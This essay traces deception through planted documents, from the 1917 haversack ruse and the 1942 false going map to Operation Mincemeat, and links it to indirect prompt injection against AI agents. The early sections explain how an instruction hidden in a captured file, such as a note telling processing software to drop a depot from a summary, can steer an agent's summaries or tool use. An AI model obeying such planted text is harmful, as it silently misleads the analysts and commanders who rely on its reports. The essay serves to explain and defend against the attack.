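# Planted documents, false radio traffic and instructions hidden in captured material: from Operation Mincemeat to AI agents

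## How captured material is exploited, and how an AI agent reads it

A planted document is one that a side in a conflict makes or places so that the other side will find it, believe it and act on it. Armies have done the same with maps, equipment, storage media and radio signals. In the best-known case, Operation Mincemeat, British officers in 1943 put false letters on a dead man and set the body adrift off Spain. The planter is the side that leaves such material, and the reader is the person, staff or machine that examines it first.

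Until recently, the reader of a captured document was almost always a person. Today it may be an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as search, email or a database to carry out a task in several steps. A person who reads a false letter may believe it and make a bad decision. An AI agent may make the same mistake, but it may also take a sentence in the letter for an order from its user and carry it out. Following a captured document from where soldiers find it to the commander's desk helps show why both tricks work.

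### From capture to report

Captured material means documents, devices, storage media or signals that an army takes from an adversary and examines for intelligence. American intelligence services call the organised collection, screening, translation and analysis of it document and media exploitation, or DOMEX. Older texts use DOCEX, which covers only documents. The U.S. Army field manual *Intelligence Interrogation* (FM 34-52, 1992) has a chapter on the procedure because the Army gave the job to interrogators for their language skills. It defines a document broadly as any recorded information, in any form, that comes from the enemy, including tapes, films, floppy disks and American papers that the enemy once held. Soldiers collect most of this material from abandoned positions and the enemy dead, and the rest from prisoners.

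Soldiers who find a document attach a tag recording the time and place of capture, their unit, the person they took it from (if any) and a short account of the circumstances. They must not write on the document itself. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006), which replaced the older manual, soldiers seal papers in a waterproof bag and may make a tag from ration-pack cardboard when they have no proper form. The tag begins the document's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it.

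Every unit that handles the document afterwards logs its serial number, sender, recipient, description and next destination. If a tag is missing, the unit has to trace the gap back through earlier holders. Any intelligence report that draws on the document must quote its number to avoid false confirmation, according to the U.S. Army's 1992 manual. Two reports based on the same letter can look like independent sources that agree, but a staff officer can tell from the shared number that they rest on one document.

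Next comes screening. An examiner reads each document quickly and puts it in one of four categories:

- Category A papers are urgent. They contain significant intelligence, such as the enemy's order of battle (which units he has and where), a new weapon, or a change in his capabilities or intentions. The examiner stops screening, sends a short spot report at once, and only then goes on to the next paper.
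- Category B papers concern codes and communications. The examiner treats them as secret, so that few people learn of the capture, and passes them to signals specialists.
- Category C papers have some general intelligence value and nothing urgent in them.
- Category D papers appear to have no value. Only translation specialists at the highest interested command may reach that verdict.

Translators then work on the papers that merit it. Units at corps level and below seldom make full translations because they take so much time. More often they translate an extract, or read the whole paper and summarise its main points. A summary requires more judgement, but a translator who knows only a related language can still write one. The Army gives the example of a Russian linguist working on a Bulgarian text. Commanders therefore often receive a short account of a paper they will never see.

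The 1992 manual includes a sample report on an invented one-page letter in Russian. In the example, a company captures the letter in an ambush at 1:20 a.m., and a translator finishes the report by 11:30. In the letter, a woman tells a soldier that his mother now works in a tank factory labeled as a sugar plant. The form has entries for the place, the unit, the circumstances of capture and the translator's name, but none for whether the translator thinks the letter is genuine. The translator could only note this in the space for remarks, which in the sample is filled in with "None".

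The categories have the same gap, because they sort papers by subject and urgency and not by how likely they are to be authentic. A planter would most like to plant a paper about a change in the enemy's intentions, and such a paper goes into Category A, which travels fastest. The intelligence staff check whether it is true later, when they compare it with prisoners' statements, intercepted signals and photographs. This is corroboration, which means support for a claim from a source that the planter does not control. The 2006 manual has one prompt for suspicion at the front line, and it concerns people more than papers. If a prisoner carries several identity documents in different names, the battalion's intelligence officer should tell the nearest counterintelligence unit.

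All this takes staff, and armies have rarely had enough. Colonel Joseph M. Cox (2010) wrote in *DOMEX*, a survey of the field in the Army's intelligence journal, that the American First Army had five people for the work from January 1944 to May 1945, while 250 to 1,000 pounds of documents came in each day. Their reports usually went out 48 hours after capture, which was often too late. In the 1991 Gulf War, American interrogation units gathered enough paper to fill 18 trailer trucks. An intelligence officer from the wars after 2001 described the section that received his documents as "virtually a black hole" because he never heard anything back.

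Cox objected that the Army had left the work to interrogators, who had prisoners to question and were too few even for that. The Defense Intelligence Agency set up a National Media Exploitation Center in 2003, the Army drafted a separate training circular on DOMEX in 2008 (Cox wanted a full field manual), and the Department of Defense issued a directive on the subject, *DoDD 3300.03*, in 2011. But by Cox's account, the data at the national centre had grown nearly tenfold since 2005, while the number of government employees had stayed at around fifty.

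He borrowed a distinction from the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel to describe what technology would have to do. In the "deep" problem, an analyst has one laptop and wants to know everything about it, including the programs on it and the other machines it has touched. In the "broad" problem, he has many devices and little time to find the few useful items among them. The broad problem suits machine reading better, and armed forces now use AI systems for some of this first reading, as a later section describes.

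### Why armies trust captured papers

The case for trusting captured documents starts with a comparison to prisoners. A prisoner may lie to help his side or please the interrogator, he may misunderstand the question, and his own officers may have misled him, so interrogators usually have to confirm his account from other sources, including captured documents. The enemy writes documents for his own use, and for this reason a 1992 U.S. Army manual called them "usually truthful and accurate". The manual acknowledges spectacular cases in which an army let falsified papers fall into enemy hands, but it treats them as famous because they are exceptions. It adds that because such fakes are so uncommon, commanders are inclined to take captured papers as genuine, a tendency that helps anyone planting a false document.

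The chapter has little else on papers left on purpose, and it includes no test for a forgery or procedure for a suspicious item. Another edition of the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Interrogation*, apparently the 1987 text that the 1992 one replaced, has much the same steps for tagging, logging and screening but no passage on falsified documents.

Cox wrote that the true significance of DOMEX is that terrorists, criminals and other adversaries "never expected their material to be captured". The intelligence from it is therefore free of the deception and exaggeration that interrogators routinely meet when they question suspects.

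This is surely right for most captured material, since nobody forges 18 trailer trucks of paper. But the argument depends on how the reader got the material, and Cox was thinking mostly of terrorists' and criminals' computers and phones. A man whose house soldiers raid at night has had no time to prepare his laptop for them, but the owner of a briefcase found beside a road or a file on a badly defended server may have had weeks to decide what is in it. The circumstances of capture recorded on the tag are the best clue to which kind of case this is. The claim that falsified papers are rare is also hard to verify, because historians and intelligence officers can count only the ones that somebody exposed, and any others are still in the archive among the genuine papers.

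Forgeries can be very rare among captured documents overall without being rare among the ones that matter. Suppose an army captures 10,000 documents, of which the enemy planted ten, or one in a thousand. Suppose also that 40 of the genuine documents reveal something important about the enemy's plans, and that all ten planted ones appear to, because a planter has no reason to forge unimportant papers. Then one in five of the 50 documents that would change a commander's mind is false. A commander who trusts these 50 as much as captured papers in general is trusting them too much, and the planter relies on that.

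A planter also benefits when interrogators check prisoners' accounts against captured documents. A truthful prisoner whose account contradicts a false document may appear to be lying.

### See, think, do

American military doctrine describes deception as a chain of three steps: see, think, do. The target, usually an enemy commander with the power to make a particular decision, sees something, draws a conclusion from it and acts on that conclusion. Planners work through the chain in reverse, deciding first what they want the target to do, then what he would have to believe to do it, and last what he would have to see to believe it.

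The U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Deception* (FM 90-2, 1988) says that deception requires false indicators, sent through the channels the enemy uses to collect information: sight, sound, smell and electronic sensors. To pass off a supporting attack as the main one, for example, a unit has to give the enemy evidence that it is the main attack. A captured document is another such channel, and one the enemy already trusts highly.

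Suppose a planter wants enemy artillery to move north, away from where he will attack. He lets an enemy patrol capture a laptop with a brigade's fuel records on it. One entry shows forty fuel trucks due at a northern river crossing on the 14th, but the trucks don't exist. If the ruse works, the enemy commander sees the entry, expects an attack in the north, and moves his guns there.

A plant can fail at any link. The patrol may leave the laptop behind, or the staff may find the file and not believe it. The commander may also believe it but do something the planter did not want, such as attacking the crossing before the trucks arrive. American planners therefore aim for an action and treat a false belief as only a step towards it. Planters also look for feedback, which is evidence that the reader has taken, believed or acted on the plant. Without feedback, the planter does not know whether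 to rely on the guns having moved.

The reader's chance to defend himself comes at the middle link. An officer can wonder why a brigade's fuel records were in an abandoned truck, ask for photographs of the roads to the crossing, or remember that the enemy has tried this before.

### How the file reaches an AI agent

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text. To make an agent, developers put an ordinary program around the model and choose a format for commands. When the model's output contains a command in that format, the surrounding program carries it out.

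Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise the fuel records and enter the depots in a map database. The program that runs the agent's model first assembles a text containing the developer's standing directions, a list of the available tools and the analyst's request. It runs the model on this text, and the model produces a command to open the file. The program opens the file, appends the contents to the text and runs the model again on the full text. The model now produces a command to add a depot to the database. The program executes it, appends the result and runs the model again, and the cycle continues until the model produces a final answer for the analyst.

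By the second cycle, the analyst's request and the enemy's file are in the same sequence of text. Developers insert markers that show where the user's message ends and a file begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than the file's. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training can make a model very likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Other software often separates commands from data more firmly. A database program, for example, can receive them through separate channels, so it treats a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. The language models in common use have no equivalent separation.

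Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. The Center's researchers also say the main weakness is that language models do not separate instructions from other data, so a model can process an instruction inside a document as it would a normal request. They found that special training helps but does not give enough protection by itself.

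Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message could guard against planted instructions, but it would make agents much less useful, since people often want them to follow a checklist in an attached file or do what a colleague asks in an email. Captured documents make the problem harder because many of them are orders. A fuel file may contain a line telling drivers to be at a depot by six in the morning. A human translator knows without thinking that the line is meant for enemy drivers and that his job is to report it. The agent has to work out from context whom each sentence addresses, and a planter can word a sentence to mislead it.

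### False content and planted instructions

Whoever planted the fuel file can now choose between two kinds of material. One is false content, which misinforms the reader, who then decides what to do. The entry about the forty trucks is an example. It can mislead a human analyst directly, or through an AI agent that copies the entry into its summary without any sign of doubt.

A planted instruction is planted material that tells the reader what to do. In the same file, the planter might use the remarks column to ask any software that processes the records to leave the southern depot out of the summary. A human translator would find this request odd and probably report it, but an AI agent might comply. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The AI system reads the planted instruction during its task and may follow it as if its user had given it. In direct prompt injection, the person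 at the keyboard types the instruction to the model himself. The indirect kind suits an enemy better because he needs no access to the system and only has to get his file read.

The planted instruction works in fewer steps than the forty trucks. The agent reads the note and follows it, and nobody has to form a belief about fuel or the enemy's intentions. The agent's summary may then mislead people through their beliefs, as older deceptions did. The analyst sees no southern depot in it, thinks the south is quiet, and advises the commander accordingly. He trusts the summary because his own side's system produced it.

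False content is also easier to check than a planted instruction. An analyst can compare a false claim with other sources, and photographs of empty roads would count against the forty trucks. An instruction is neither true nor false, so no photograph can refute it, and its effect in this example is an omission, which leaves the analyst with no claim to check. Provenance is of limited help because the tag records where soldiers found the laptop but not who wrote each line in the file. The tag and the log can be accurate, and the file can be the brigade's real fuel record with one line added.

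The serial number leads back to the original, and someone who reads the whole file may notice the note if it is visible. The Help Net Security summary describes instructions that attackers hid in the markup or metadata of web pages, where a person looking at the page would not normally see them. Someone also needs time to read the original, and the agent usually has the job because there are too few readers.

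How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only write summaries, the instruction can make it leave things out or distort them. If it can also send messages, change a database or run code, the planter can get it to do those things too. The Center for Internet Security's researchers warn that the privileged access that makes such tools useful also attracts attackers. Agents don't obey every planted instruction, so researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an AI system follows the planted instruction. The experiments are covered later in this report.

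## The haversack of 1917 and the minefield map of 1942

A British army attacked Gaza in March and April 1917 and failed both times. Gaza was the coastal end of a line that two Ottoman armies held against any advance from Sinai into Palestine. The inland end was Beersheba, a small town with wells in dry country. For the third attempt General Edmund Allenby, the new British commander, planned to pin the defenders at Gaza while infantry attacked Beersheba directly and mounted troops rode round its eastern side. The plan was much more likely to work if the Ottomans still expected the main attack at Gaza.

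To encourage that belief, British officers arranged for an Ottoman patrol to capture a haversack, or shoulder bag, full of false papers. Historians call this the haversack ruse.

### What the bag held

Warfare History Network gives the traditional account of the plan. A staff officer would ride out as if on reconnaissance, let an Ottoman patrol chase him, pretend to be wounded, and drop the bag, which he had just stained with his horse's blood. The Military Intelligence Museum dates the drop to 10 October 1917, three weeks before the attack, and reports that observers saw the Turks find the bag and carry it off.

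The papers pointed to a main attack on Gaza in November and a diversion at Beersheba. They also mentioned a French landing on the Syrian coast, well north of Gaza, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2019). The museum says the British included personal letters and £20, a large sum at the time, to make the loss look accidental.

A letter printed in the London weekly The Spectator (1956) gives a more detailed inventory. Its writer claimed that there had been two bags and that he had dropped one of them on 12 September. By his account, it held a summons to a conference with the commander-in-chief, and minutes of that conference with a map of troop movements towards the coast. In a memorandum, Captain Lloyd, a member of parliament, called the country around Beersheba unsuitable for mounted troops. In a chatty letter, a naval friend mentioned seeing the Turkish right flank (the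 Gaza end) from his ship and wished the army luck in attacking it. The owner's wife wrote from England, complaining about the air raids on London.

The museum also lists cipher information that would help the Turks read more of the false British radio traffic. If this is right, it was probably the most useful item in the bag. An intelligence officer who uses a captured cipher to read an enemy message may well trust the message because he worked to get it. He may also count it as corroboration of the papers, although the same British staff wrote both. Quoting a document number in every report would not expose the link, because the message reached him by radio.

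However, the evidence for the cipher is thin. The writer in The Spectator did not include one in his list, though he was describing a different bag. Major Sean Childs (2023), in *Beersheba and the Art of Deception*, an article for the Australian Army, discusses the false wireless messages but does not connect them with the haversack. The messages are well attested, but the cipher may be a later addition to the story.

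### The orders and signals behind it

The haversack was a small part of a larger scheme, which the military history blog Weapons and Warfare credits to Philip Chetwode, one of Allenby's generals. The blog also describes a letter in which Allenby asked headquarters in Cairo for more troops, aircraft and guns. He knew Cairo had none to spare, and he leaked the request to German and Turkish agents so that they would think him too weak for a serious campaign.

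Childs describes the rest of the deception. The British set up a camp on Cyprus, laid buoys as if to guide transport ships, and asked the islanders about supplies for a large force, which started the gossip they wanted. Off the coast north of Gaza, the navy pretended to take soundings while small craft made a show of activity. Wireless messages suggested that a landing would take place there and that any move against Beersheba would be a feint later in the year. Four days before the real attack, British guns began shelling Gaza, more heavily each day, as though to prepare for an assault.

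Meanwhile the troops for Beersheba moved only at night. They left their camps standing, with fires burning and lights in the tents, and British aircraft kept enemy observers away. Mounted patrols, often a division strong, had been riding up to Beersheba for weeks so the defenders would grow used to them.

Allenby could not hide large numbers of horsemen near Beersheba, but the false papers explained them in advance as part of a feint. An Ottoman officer who saw more cavalry than usual would have had reason to trust the papers more, even though the cavalry was a true sign of the coming attack.

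### The dispute over Meinertzhagen

For decades the credit went to Richard Meinertzhagen, an intelligence officer on Allenby's staff, who claimed that he had thought of the ruse and ridden out with the bag himself. Popular magazines repeated the story from the 1920s onwards, and Lord Wavell, a British general, included it in his history of the campaign.

In *The Meinertzhagen Mystery* (2007), the American writer Brian Garfield argued that the deception took place but that nearly everything Meinertzhagen claimed about his part in it was false. Garfield credited the idea to James Belgrave, a 21-year-old lieutenant colonel who had joined the intelligence staff in July 1917. Belgrave described the scheme in a secret memorandum to Allenby and suggested what to put in the bag. The memorandum ran to seven typed pages, according to michaeldr (2018), a Great War Forum member following up Garfield's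 footnotes. Garfield named the rider as Captain Arthur Neate, citing Neate's diary, which Neate's stepdaughter let him copy, and letters from Neate that Meinertzhagen had kept among his papers.

Childs considers the matter settled against Meinertzhagen, but says only that the rider was more likely Neate. The case for Belgrave looks stronger than the case for Neate, since a memorandum written before the event is better evidence than later memory. Neate's diary is also good evidence, but like Meinertzhagen's account, it is one man's word about his own exploit.

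In the 1956 letter, the writer still accepted that Meinertzhagen had dropped a bag, although he remarked that the circumstances of the two drops might seem "suspiciously similar". His date is almost a month before the museum's, while Weapons and Warfare puts Neate's ride in early October. Perhaps the British dropped two bags. If Garfield is right that Meinertzhagen dropped none, there may have been only one, which Meinertzhagen claimed as his own and dated later.

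Who rode out matters to a study of planted documents because the results are not well documented from other sources, and a man who invented his own part in a deception may also have exaggerated its success.

### What the other side said

According to the letter in The Spectator, a Turkish patrol picked up the writer's bag, earned a reward for it, and passed it to Lieutenant Schilling, the German intelligence officer at Beersheba. Schilling thought it "too good to be true", but the Turkish commander believed it. The writer does not explain how he learned this. He thought no one could know what effect the two bags had on the outcome.

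In a history published in Istanbul in 1921, the Ottoman lieutenant colonel Hüseyin Hüsnü Emir blamed the defeat mostly on Friedrich Kress von Kressenstein, the German general who commanded the Ottoman 8th Army. He wrote that Kress had based his whole strategy on a "captured British book", which said the English would attack at Gaza and only pretend to attack Beersheba, where there was too little water for an attack from the east. The Australian War Memorial's *The view from the other side*, a teaching page that reprints the passage, identifies the book with the contents of the haversack. That is a reasonable guess, since the message is nearly the same, but Hüsnü does not mention a bag in the passage.

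Kress had given his explanation to Ottoman headquarters on 18 November 1917, less than three weeks after the battle. Beersheba had thirteen battalions, six batteries and a cavalry division, which he thought enough to hold strong positions against an attack over open ground. He blamed the corps commander on the spot for splitting up his reserves until only one battalion remained. He admitted he had expected the main attack at Gaza and a diversion at Beersheba. He also said he had to watch for a landing on the coast, and that a water shortage had kept him from holding reserves near Beersheba.

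The British wanted Kress to believe this, but the extract that the Australian War Memorial prints contains no reference to captured papers. Kress might have left them out because they made him look foolish. He also had good reasons for his view without them, since the British had already attacked Gaza twice and he could see how little water there was around Beersheba. Hüsnü was building a case against Kress, and that case was stronger if Kress had been fooled by a planted book than if he had misjudged the ground.

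The blogger lennybendavid, in *By Way of Deception, Thou Shall Do War*, makes the popular claim that the haversack led Ottoman and German forces to move troops west from the Beersheba area to Gaza. Neither officer supports this. Kress describes refusing to reinforce a substantial garrison, not reducing it. On the evidence, the haversack at most helped to keep reserves away from Beersheba, along with the shelling, the signs of a landing and the lack of water. On 31 October the attackers took the town and its wells, and Gaza fell a week later.

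### The map at Alam el Halfa

Writers on wartime deception often say that in August 1942 the British put a corpse in a wrecked scout car in an Egyptian minefield, opposite the German 90th Light Division. The body carried a false map of the British minefields. In this account, the Germans trusted the map, and their tanks followed it into soft sand and bogged down. Writers who repeat the story cite Roger Morgan's 1986 article in *After the Battle* and Captain Kevin Smith's 2002 article in *Military Review*, both published more than forty years after the event.

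A much earlier account appears in the official despatch of General Harold Alexander, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, which The London Gazette (1948) printed in February 1948. In a footnote, Alexander says that the Eighth Army deliberately abandoned an armoured car shortly before the battle, with a false "going" map inside, a map that shows how easily vehicles can cross each stretch of ground. His account includes no corpse or minefield map.

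The Germans and Italians under Erwin Rommel planned to break through the southern end of the British line and then turn north towards the sea. Alexander's main fear was that their tanks would sweep wide, around the far side of the Alam el Halfa ridge, and cut the British off from Alexandria. The false map was therefore meant mainly to steer them into a prepared defence. It showed very bad ground across the wide route and a belt of good ground leading up to the ridge, where British tanks and guns were waiting. The despatch does mention soft sand, which the German tanks crossed on their way north to the ridge, and this may be where the popular version got that detail.

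Alexander believed the trick had worked, citing Wilhelm von Thoma, a German general whom the British captured later that year. Thoma told them that the Germans had meant to go round the ridge to the north-east but had changed their plan because of the map.

Ronald Walker doubted this in *Alam Halfa and Alamein*, a volume of New Zealand's official history of the war. He accepted that the map existed. A New Zealand officer who helped prepare it had described the work, and others had told how the makers marked and stained it to look used. But Walker pointed out that Thoma did not reach Africa until the battle was well over, so he can only have known about the map from other people. Thoma was also answering a direct question about it, and may have said what he thought would please his interrogator.

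Walker had two further objections, the first about the timetable. The minefields delayed Rommel's tanks for much of the first night, leaving them well behind schedule on the morning of 31 August. The original plan was for them to drive further east before turning north. Because they were late, Rommel ordered them to turn north-east from where they were, and the map's false details began only east of that point. Walker concluded that the map's effect must have been negligible.

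This is a strong argument against the story of tanks lured into sand, but a weaker one against Alexander's account. A map showing bad ground to the east might discourage a commander from sending his tanks there at all. But Rommel had an obvious reason to take the shorter route, and he soon had another as his petrol ran short. By the evening of 1 September he had decided to withdraw.

Walker's other objection is that the Germans had little use for a captured map of routes. Rommel's headquarters gave its subordinate commanders objectives and left them to find their own way. The commanders treated difficult ground as another form of enemy resistance, to discover by quick reconnaissance and then overcome or avoid. Walker thought those who praised the ruse had only "a hazy idea of German tactical methods".

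The minefield version is harder to test. *Alam Halfa and Alamein* also records that Rommel and his staff had thought the southern minefields a minor obstacle, but by Alexander's account Rommel's men needed six hours under fire to clear two gaps in them. A false minefield map might cause that kind of mistake, but neither Alexander nor Walker mentions one, and Walker blames hasty reconnaissance. The corpse in the story may come from Operation Mincemeat, which took place the following year, but that is only a guess based on how often the 1942 story appears as a forerunner to it.

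### A belief and a route

The two plants depended on different responses from the people who found them. The haversack was meant to mislead the enemy about Allenby's intentions. For it to work, an intelligence officer had to accept the papers, and a general had to weigh them against everything else he knew and then decide where to keep his reserves. Schilling's doubts, if the letter in The Spectator is accurate, show one point at which the attempt could have failed.

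A false map can work with less thought from its reader. An officer leading a column can follow the belt of good ground it shows without forming any opinion about British plans. The map is still false content, but it comes close to a planted instruction. The British later gave actual instructions, sending false orders by radio. According to Walker, the map did not mislead the Germans because their officers did not take routes from paper without looking at the ground.

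The two also differ in how soon a reader could detect the deception. A scout car sent ahead could find soft sand within an hour by getting stuck in it. Nobody at Gaza could check the papers about November until Allenby attacked.

In both cases the planters had trouble judging whether they had succeeded. Soldiers had seen the Turks carry off the bag, but this proved only that it had arrived, and Kress's failure to reinforce Beersheba had several other possible causes. When the German tanks turned towards the ridge at Alam el Halfa, Alexander thought his precautions had clearly worked, but the tanks were running late, which would have made them turn the same way. An enemy's action is weak evidence that a deception worked if he already had other reasons to take it. The enemy's own messages about the document would be better evidence, and in 1943 British codebreakers could read some of those.

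## Operation Mincemeat, 1943

Allied leaders met at Casablanca in January 1943 and chose Sicily as their target after North Africa. They code-named the invasion Husky and planned to launch it by July. Winston Churchill reputedly said that anyone but a fool would know the target was Sicily. The Allies could not hide the ships and troops they were gathering, so they tried to convince the Germans that they were going somewhere else.

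The Allies knew that Adolf Hitler feared an invasion of the Balkans, which supplied German industry with copper, bauxite, chrome and oil. Their main deception plan, Operation Barclay, played on this fear. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998), a U.S. Air Force study, describes its central invention, a "Twelfth Army" of twelve non-existent divisions in the eastern Mediterranean that threatened Greece and Crete. Double agents reported on this army, and the British recruited Greek interpreters and collected Greek maps and money. Dummy tanks stood in Syria. The real headquarters for the Sicily invasion, at Tunis, used landlines instead of radio where it could.

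Operation Mincemeat was one part of this scheme. In April 1943 a British submarine left a body dressed as a Royal Marines officer in the sea off Spain. It carried letters in which senior commanders discussed a landing in Greece and hinted at another in Sardinia.

### The Trout memo and the crash off Cádiz

In September 1939 Rear Admiral John Godfrey, the director of British naval intelligence, circulated a paper that compared deceiving an enemy to fly fishing. It became known as the Trout memo. The historian Ben Macintyre thinks Godfrey's assistant Ian Fleming, who later created James Bond, wrote most of it. The memo lists 54 ways to fool or lure the enemy. Number 28, "A Suggestion (not a very nice one)", came from a book by Basil Thomson. The idea was to dress a corpse as an airman, put despatches in his pockets and drop him on the coast, as if his parachute had failed.

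An accident three years later showed where such a body might be useful. In September 1942 an aircraft flying from Britain to Gibraltar crashed off Cádiz, in southern Spain, killing everyone aboard. One passenger, Paymaster-Lieutenant James Hadden Turner, was carrying a letter that disclosed when General Dwight Eisenhower would reach Gibraltar for the coming invasion of North Africa. Turner's body washed up near Tarifa, and the Spanish authorities returned it with the letter still on it. British technicians concluded that nobody had opened the envelope.

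Another passenger, a French agent, had been carrying a notebook. The British learned from other intelligence that the Germans had copied it and then dismissed it as disinformation, though it was genuine. So Spain, while officially neutral, was letting Germany see at least some of the papers that reached its shores. But the crash also suggested that a planted document might be disbelieved or never read, since the most valuable paper on the aircraft had come back unread.

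A month after the crash, Charles Cholmondeley, an air force officer working for the security service MI5, proposed a version of the memo's idea. He wanted to take a body from a London hospital, fill its lungs with water, put documents in an inside pocket and drop it from an aircraft. The Twenty Committee, which ran Britain's double agents, considered the plan unworkable but thought it had potential. It assigned Ewen Montagu, a barrister in naval intelligence, to develop it with Cholmondeley.

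### The letters

Montagu set three conditions for the main document. It should identify the false target clearly but casually. It should present Sicily and one other place as cover targets that the Allies would only pretend to attack. And it should be an unofficial letter that would not normally go by diplomatic courier or in cipher.

The third condition dealt with the obvious objection that no sensible staff would entrust an invasion plan to one officer on an aeroplane. But generals do write to each other privately about things they would rather keep out of the official files. After several unconvincing drafts, the planners asked the supposed author, Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, to write the letter himself. Nye was vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, and he addressed the letter to General Harold Alexander, the commander who later vouched for the false map at Alam el Halfa.

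Nye complained about American medals for British soldiers and discussed a new commander for the Guards. He also wrote that the Germans had been strengthening their defences in Greece and Crete, so the 5th Division would get an extra brigade group for its landing south of Cape Araxos, and the 56th Division would get similar help at Kalamata. Both places are in the Peloponnese, in southern mainland Greece. He named Sicily and the Dodecanese, an Aegean island group, as the cover targets.

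Montagu had two reasons for naming Sicily as the cover target in the letter. If the Germans decided that the letter was a plant, he did not want Sicily to be the obvious alternative. If they believed it, any accurate leak about Sicily would look like part of the cover plan. The false papers at Beersheba had explained away real cavalry in the same way. A very suspicious reader, however, might wonder why the letter ruled out the most likely target.

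The planners also used the real code name, Husky, for the imaginary landing in Greece. Bacon thinks this was deliberate. A German who later came across the word in an intercepted signal or a prisoner's statement would have taken it as further evidence of the Greek plan.

In a second letter, Vice-Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten, the head of Combined Operations, introduced the courier to the naval commander in the Mediterranean as an expert on landings. Mountbatten wrote that the courier was on loan only "until the assault is over". Montagu added a laboured joke about sardines, hoping the Germans would take it as a hint at Sardinia.

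### Major Martin

The planners needed a body that could pass for the victim of an air crash at sea. Sir Bernard Spilsbury, the leading pathologist of the day, told them that victims of such crashes often die of shock, so the lungs need not be full of water, which widened the choice of bodies. He also thought that Spanish doctors, as Roman Catholics, would avoid a post-mortem unless the cause of death was very important.

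Bentley Purchase, a London coroner, looked for a body that no relative would claim. In January he offered the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died from eating rat poison. When Montagu said that the thin corpse did not look like a fit officer, Purchase replied that it only had to look like a staff officer. The planners debated whether an autopsy would be thorough enough to detect the poison, according to The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*. Purchase thought the small amount in the body would escape notice after several days in the sea.

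The public did not learn Michael's name until 1996, when the amateur historian Roger Morgan found it in the Public Record Office. A later book claimed that the body came from HMS Dasher, a ship that blew up in March 1943. The historian Denis Smyth rejects this because the operation's records identify the body as Michael's.

Michael became Captain (Acting Major) William Martin of the Royal Marines. Several real Marines officers of about that rank were named Martin, so a German who looked for a Major Martin would have found some. The Marines came under the Admiralty, so any enquiry about the death would go to Montagu's own division. An acting major was senior enough to carry secret papers but not so senior that the Germans would expect to have heard of him.

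Photographs taken of the body for the identity card clearly showed a dead man, so an MI5 officer who resembled him posed instead. The planners presented Martin's cards as recent replacements for lost ones, because new cards would otherwise look odd on a long-serving officer. Montagu spent weeks rubbing the cards on his trousers, and Cholmondeley, who was about the right size, wore the uniform to make it look used.

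Pocket litter is the intelligence term for the ordinary things in a person's pockets. Martin had a photograph of an invented fiancée called Pam, two love letters from her, and a receipt for a diamond ring costing £53 10s 6d. He also had a pompous letter from his father and a demand from Lloyds Bank about an overdraft of £79 19s 2d. MI5 scientists tested which inks would stay legible in seawater and recommended common brands.

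The papers included theatre ticket stubs and a bill for four nights at a London club, which an investigator could use to reconstruct Martin's movements in London from 18 to 24 April. They implied that he was alive there less than a week before he turned up off Spain, and so must have flown. They also concealed that the corpse was about three months old. The planners had actually sealed the body in a canister on 17 April, and the submarine HMS Seraph left Scotland with it two days later.

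Montagu worried that Spanish officials would be reluctant to search a dead man's clothes, so he put the letters in an official briefcase. Because two or three letters would fit in a pocket, he justified the briefcase by adding proof copies of a pamphlet on combined operations, with a letter in which Mountbatten asked Eisenhower to write a foreword. He looped the case's chain round the belt of the trench coat because he thought no officer would keep it on his wrist through a long flight. Popular accounts often wrongly attach it to the dead man's wrist.

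### Huelva

The planners chose the coast near Huelva, in south-western Spain, mainly because they wanted Adolf Clauss to read the letters. Clauss, the German consul's son, worked there for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and had good contacts among Spanish officials. The navy's hydrographer also advised that the tides and currents suited the plan, and Montagu trusted Francis Haselden, the British vice-consul.

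Colonel John Bevan, who coordinated British deception, warned Churchill that the Spaniards might return the papers unread, as had happened with Turner's letter. Churchill replied, "We shall have to get the body back and give it another swim." Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, gave final approval on 17 April.

Seraph released the body early on 30 April, and a fisherman found it at about 9:30 that morning. Two Spanish doctors began an autopsy at midday on 1 May. Haselden attended, and because it was hot and the corpse smelled, he suggested that they finish and go to lunch. They agreed, and certified that Major Martin had died of asphyxiation through immersion in the sea. The next day the Spanish buried him with military honours.

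The planners had more reason to fear the post-mortem than any other check. Spilsbury's advice about Catholic doctors proved only partly right, because the doctors did start one. Montagu also hoped that a doctor who expected a drowning would not look closely at the fluid in decomposing lungs. A fuller examination might have shown that the man had died long before the date on his theatre tickets.

The planners had counted on Clauss to get the papers, but the Spanish navy would not give the briefcase to him or the Abwehr agents working with him. On 5 May the navy sent the case to its headquarters near Cádiz, where German sympathisers photographed the contents without opening the letters. If the navy had then returned the case to the British, the operation would have failed.

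Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, a senior Abwehr officer in Madrid, asked the head of the service, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, to press the Spanish personally, and the Spanish gave way. Their technicians wound each damp letter tightly round a probe and drew it out past the flap of the envelope, leaving the wax seal intact. They photographed the letters, soaked them in salt water for 24 hours and put them back. The Germans received the contents on 8 May, and the British got their briefcase back on 11 May. Macintyre, quoted in The Washington Times (2010), accepts that the operation needed skill, timing and judgement, but also calls it the luckiest deception of the war.

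### The German assessment

The first full German assessment of the letters, dated 11 May, came from Lieutenant Colonel Alexis Baron von Roenne, the chief analyst at Fremde Heere West, the German army's intelligence department covering the western Allies. He addressed it to the operations staff of the armed forces high command. Macintyre quotes much of it in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026).

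Von Roenne accepted almost everything. He expected large landings in both halves of the Mediterranean. He thought the eastern force would land at Kalamata and Cape Araxos under the code name Husky, and that the western attack was code-named Brimstone and used Sicily as its cover. He took the sardines to mean Sardinia. He also reasoned that the western operation must be a small commando-style raid, which suited an island, because Mountbatten wanted Martin back after the assault.

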